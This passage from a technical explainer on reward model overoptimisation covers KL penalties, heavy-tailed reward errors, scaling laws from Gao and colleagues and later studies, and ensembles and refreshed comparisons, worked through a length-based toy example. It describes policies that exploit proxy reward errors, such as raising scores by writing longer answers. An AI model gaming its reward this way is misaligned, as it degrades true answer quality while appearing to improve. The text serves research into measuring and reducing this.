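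If the training answers come from the starting model and scores lie between 0 and 1, the penalty limits how far the reward model's error can rise above its training error. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy can make no answer more than e^(1/β) times as likely as before, so the reward model's mean squared error on that policy's answers is at most e^(1/β) times its training value. This factor is about 2.7 when β is 1, but about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

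The KL penalty can fail when scores have no upper limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as true value plus error and study heavy-tailed errors, whose probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Suppose that probability is 1/x². Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million answers. A policy that produces them once in a thousand answers raises its average reward by about 2, with a KL divergence of only 0.006. With errors above a million, the same gain requires a divergence of about 0.00001. If errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 2 would require a divergence of at least 2.

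Kwa and colleagues prove that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, while achieving no more true value than that model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises the policy's true value without limit.

It matters a great deal whether the reward model's error is independent of an answer's true value. In one counterexample, true value follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers worth between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has light tails. But extremely high scores nearly always come from middling answers with large errors, so beyond some point selecting for higher scores doesn't find better answers.

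Errors caused by a reward model's form are unlikely to be independent of quality. In the length example, the error is bounded, so it has light tails, but among long answers it grows as quality falls.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear evidence of heavy tails in two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. If 1% of a policy's outputs were the highest-scoring sequence they found, the policy would gain only about 0.02 in reward, at a KL divergence of more than 13. They couldn't search every sequence, and reward models have changed since 2024.

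More recent theory directly measures the damage from a class of reward functions that is too narrow. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines misspecification as the smallest worst-case error, over all prompts and answers, that any function in the class can achieve. When the class is straight lines and the true quality is x − x², misspecification is 0.02 if lengths go up to 0.4 and 0.125 if they go up to 1. The paper proves bounds on regret under a KL penalty that include an explicit term for misspecification and reduce to earlier results when the class contains the true reward.

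These bounds don't apply directly to a reward model fitted once and then frozen. The learner in the analysis observes the true reward, with noise, for each action it takes, and the algorithm must be given the amount of misspecification in advance. The result for multi-step tasks also requires certain conditions on the learner's uncertainty.

### The first systematic measurements

Measuring overoptimisation with people would require many judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers held out 10% of these for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

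They used two methods of optimisation. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β isn't the penalty weight. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger proxies gave better results. For reinforcement learning, the fits could use the same α for all proxy sizes, while β fell as the proxy grew. If α is 1, reducing β from 1/2 to 1/3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 55 and raises the gold score there from 1.36 to 2.46.

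The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

More data also improved the gold score, but the fitted constants varied less regularly with data than with size. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, while training for four passes over the same data instead of one made no difference.

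Adding a KL penalty had an effect similar to stopping early. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold score, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same divergence.

Random errors can't explain the fall in the gold score. If true quality and error are independent and both normal, the expected gain in true quality is a fixed share of the gain in the proxy score:

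variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

With equal variances, half of each gain in the proxy's score is a gain in true quality, so true quality never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike the training data, such as when a proxy has learned that longer answers are always better. Kwa and colleagues similarly suspect that the proxies' errors depended on true quality.

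*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern without a separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement learning formula to policies trained by DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. Correcting for length in training didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

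### Larger models and more data

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the best-of-n experiment with newer models to study how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each.

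In their theory, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The square root of K appears because the best of many random draws from a normal distribution improves only slowly with the number of draws. The log M appears because M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, and the policy can't knowingly pick a good answer that no comparison says anything about.

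The best K therefore grows with log M, so ten times as much data adds only about 2.3 to K, up to a constant factor. Increasing M from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by 40%, and doubling it from there would add less than 3%.

This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiment's peak gains with error-free labels, and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about as well. The results were similar when the researchers reweighted the sampled answers to imitate the best policy under a KL penalty. They didn't train any policies or use human preferences.

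The theory describes a limit on what any method can learn from the data, whatever function class the method uses. It gives each answer an independent random quality, so it doesn't describe how a network generalises from one answer to another. A limit on the proxy's form should stop the gain from growing as M rises. The good fits suggest that the proxies hadn't clearly reached such a limit by 300,000 comparisons, but √log M grows so slowly at that size that a plateau would be hard to detect.

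A reward model's size also affects the policy trained with it. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its score by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The larger reward model also gave the best results on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended chat, with scores adjusted for style. Accuracy on a mathematics test was about 3% higher than with the smaller one, while results on code barely differed.

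This may mean that the smaller network couldn't represent what makes a long answer good. It may also mean that the larger one started from better features or learned more from the same comparisons.

### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the policy

In the length example, the line would be 100% accurate on a benchmark drawn from the training range. Real benchmarks cover many more kinds of answer, but they still use only answers collected before the policy began to change.

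Benchmark scores are more useful when the policy doesn't change. Malik and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 is a good guide to how well a reward model picks the best of several existing answers. For reinforcement learning, they consider high accuracy necessary but not sufficient. They advise developers to use a top-scoring reward model's training recipe in their own set-up instead of using the finished model.

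*R-Align* (2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. It used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy under the same conditions, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and following instructions, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. *Nemotron-Cascade* likewise found that a higher RewardBench score didn't always lead to a better ArenaHard score. Raychev and colleagues' more accurate judge, described earlier, also produced a worse policy than its predecessor did.

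One reason is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, while training doesn't. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. In the simplest version of their model, the score that determines an answer's probability grows at the rate

probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

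Suppose a policy writes a bad answer worth 0 with probability 60%, a mediocre one worth 0.5 with probability 39%, and an excellent one worth 1 with probability 1%. The average reward is 0.205. In training, the mediocre answer's probability initially grows at a rate of 0.115, and the excellent one's at only 0.008. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at 0, only the excellent answer's probability grows. The error can therefore help the policy even though it makes the reward model less accurate.

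Shang and colleagues also prove that reward errors on very improbable answers have little effect within a limited training time. An overrated answer may therefore be harmless if the policy hardly ever writes it. But when training is long, the proof requires the answer's probability to be extremely small. A policy can also become more likely to write an overrated answer by learning to write similar ones. In the length example, rewarding answers of length 0.4 over shorter ones could make even longer answers more likely.

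Their adjusted measures of accuracy, which give more weight to harmful errors, usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. *Personalized RewardBench* reports that its benchmark tracks results from best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning much better than other benchmarks do. The benchmark tests personal preferences, so this may not carry over to general-purpose reward models.

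### Ensembles and shared errors

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately. Developers can average their scores, or lower an answer's score when the models disagree about it. Disagreement is a useful warning only if the models make different mistakes.

Suppose ten developers each fit a line to 100 ratings from the training range, where the rating noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. At x = 1, their predictions typically differ from the average by about 0.07, but all are too high by about 0.63. A developer who subtracts two standard deviations of the predictions from every score still ranks x = 1 first, at 0.49, compared with 0.23 for x = 0.4. Fitting more lines would only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong value.

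A parabola fitted to plenty of data would predict about 0 at x = 1, so including one in the ensemble would expose the problem. This is a reason to vary the members' form as well as their samples and random starting weights. Language reward models built on the same base model may also share that model's biases. Averaging the outputs of single-score models cannot represent a preference cycle, because the average is also a single score.

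Aouad and colleagues cite several papers which found that ensembles or deliberately pessimistic scores reduce overoptimisation. In the title of one of these papers, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) state that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". One would expect this if an ensemble's members share some errors but not others.

### Fresh comparisons on the policy's own answers

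Developers can also collect new judgements of the policy's answers during training and refit the reward model. This gives the model data on answers that were previously unfamiliar, but it doesn't expand the set of reward functions the model can represent.

After the first round in the length example, the policy writes answers of length 1. Suppose the developer rates some of these and refits the line, with half the data from the original range and half from x = 1. The new line has a slope of −0.15, so the next policy writes answers of length 0, which, like those of length 1, are worth 0. A sloped line always has its maximum at one end, so no choice of data can produce a line whose only maximum is at x = 0.5.

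Smaller steps work much better, because each line only has to show which way to move next. Suppose the policy's answer lengths always cover a range 0.4 wide, and the developer fits each new line only to the current range. If the centre of the range is c, the best line has a slope of 1 − 2c. The slope is 0.6 when the centre is 0.2 and 0.2 when it is 0.4, so the policy keeps writing longer answers. When the centre reaches the best length, 0.5, the slope is zero and the answers stop getting longer.

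Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a similar result for omitted attributes. If a person keeps updating the reward to cover the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, each sufficiently small step improves true value. This requires that the agent waste no resources and change the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. If the agent can also hold the omitted attributes constant, and the person chooses which attributes to reward at each step, the process reaches the best possible state.

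Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that refreshing the reward model k times, at equal distances, would raise the gold score by βd log k. They didn't test this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same after every refresh. Refreshing leaves the α term unchanged, so the gain comes from the β term, which mostly reflects errors on unfamiliar answers.

### What a larger class costs

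Using a parabola instead of a line removes the approximation error, but a parabola has one more coefficient to estimate, and extrapolating magnifies any error in that coefficient. The table assumes ratings spread evenly over the training range, again with noise of 0.1.

| Function and data | Systematic error at x = 1 | Typical random error at x = 1 | Fits that pick x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, 100 ratings | 0.63 | 0.07 | All |
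| Line, 10,000 ratings | 0.63 | 0.007 | All |
| Parabola, 100 ratings | 0 | 0.53 | About 23% |
| Parabola, 10,000 ratings | 0 | 0.05 | Almost none |

With 100 ratings, the parabola's random error is nearly as large as the line's systematic error, and almost a quarter of parabolas still score the worst answer highest. A larger class of functions therefore needs either more data or data from the region of answers the policy will produce. Ratings at x = 1 would improve the parabola far more than the same number of extra ratings between 0 and 0.4.

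### Telling errors of form from errors of data

The table also suggests how to separate the two kinds of error. Researchers can keep the form fixed, collect more data of the same kind, and measure how much the error on the policy's answers shrinks. The part that shrinks is estimation error. The rest may come from the form or from gaps in the data, since fitting a parabola can't reveal the effect of a feature that never varies in the training answers.

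Adding data from the poorly predicted region helps to distinguish a lack of data from a model class that is too narrow. If the reward model learns the new answers and still predicts the old ones correctly, it lacked data. If it improves on the new answers only by getting the old ones wrong, as the line does, its model class is probably too narrow. Researchers would also have to rule out poor optimisation, for example by training longer or from different starting weights.

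Gao and colleagues varied the proxy's size while keeping the data fixed at 90,000 comparisons. This does not isolate the effect of being able to represent more reward functions, because larger networks also tended to learn more from each added comparison. For best-of-n sampling, they also trained every combination of size and amount of data. They found weak evidence that two proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. If this holds generally, how well a proxy withstands optimisation in this setting depends mostly on its average loss and less on the source of its error.

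Synthetic experiments allow a cleaner test because researchers choose the true reward. A proxy with exactly the same architecture as the gold model could in principle reproduce it, so any remaining error would come from the data or the training. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues report such a proxy, because all of theirs were smaller than the gold model.

In both studies the gold standard was a reward model that gives each answer one score, so the measured overoptimisation doesn't include errors that arise because a single score can't express people's preferences. To include those errors, researchers could use judges whose preferences form a cycle or who want different things as the gold standard.
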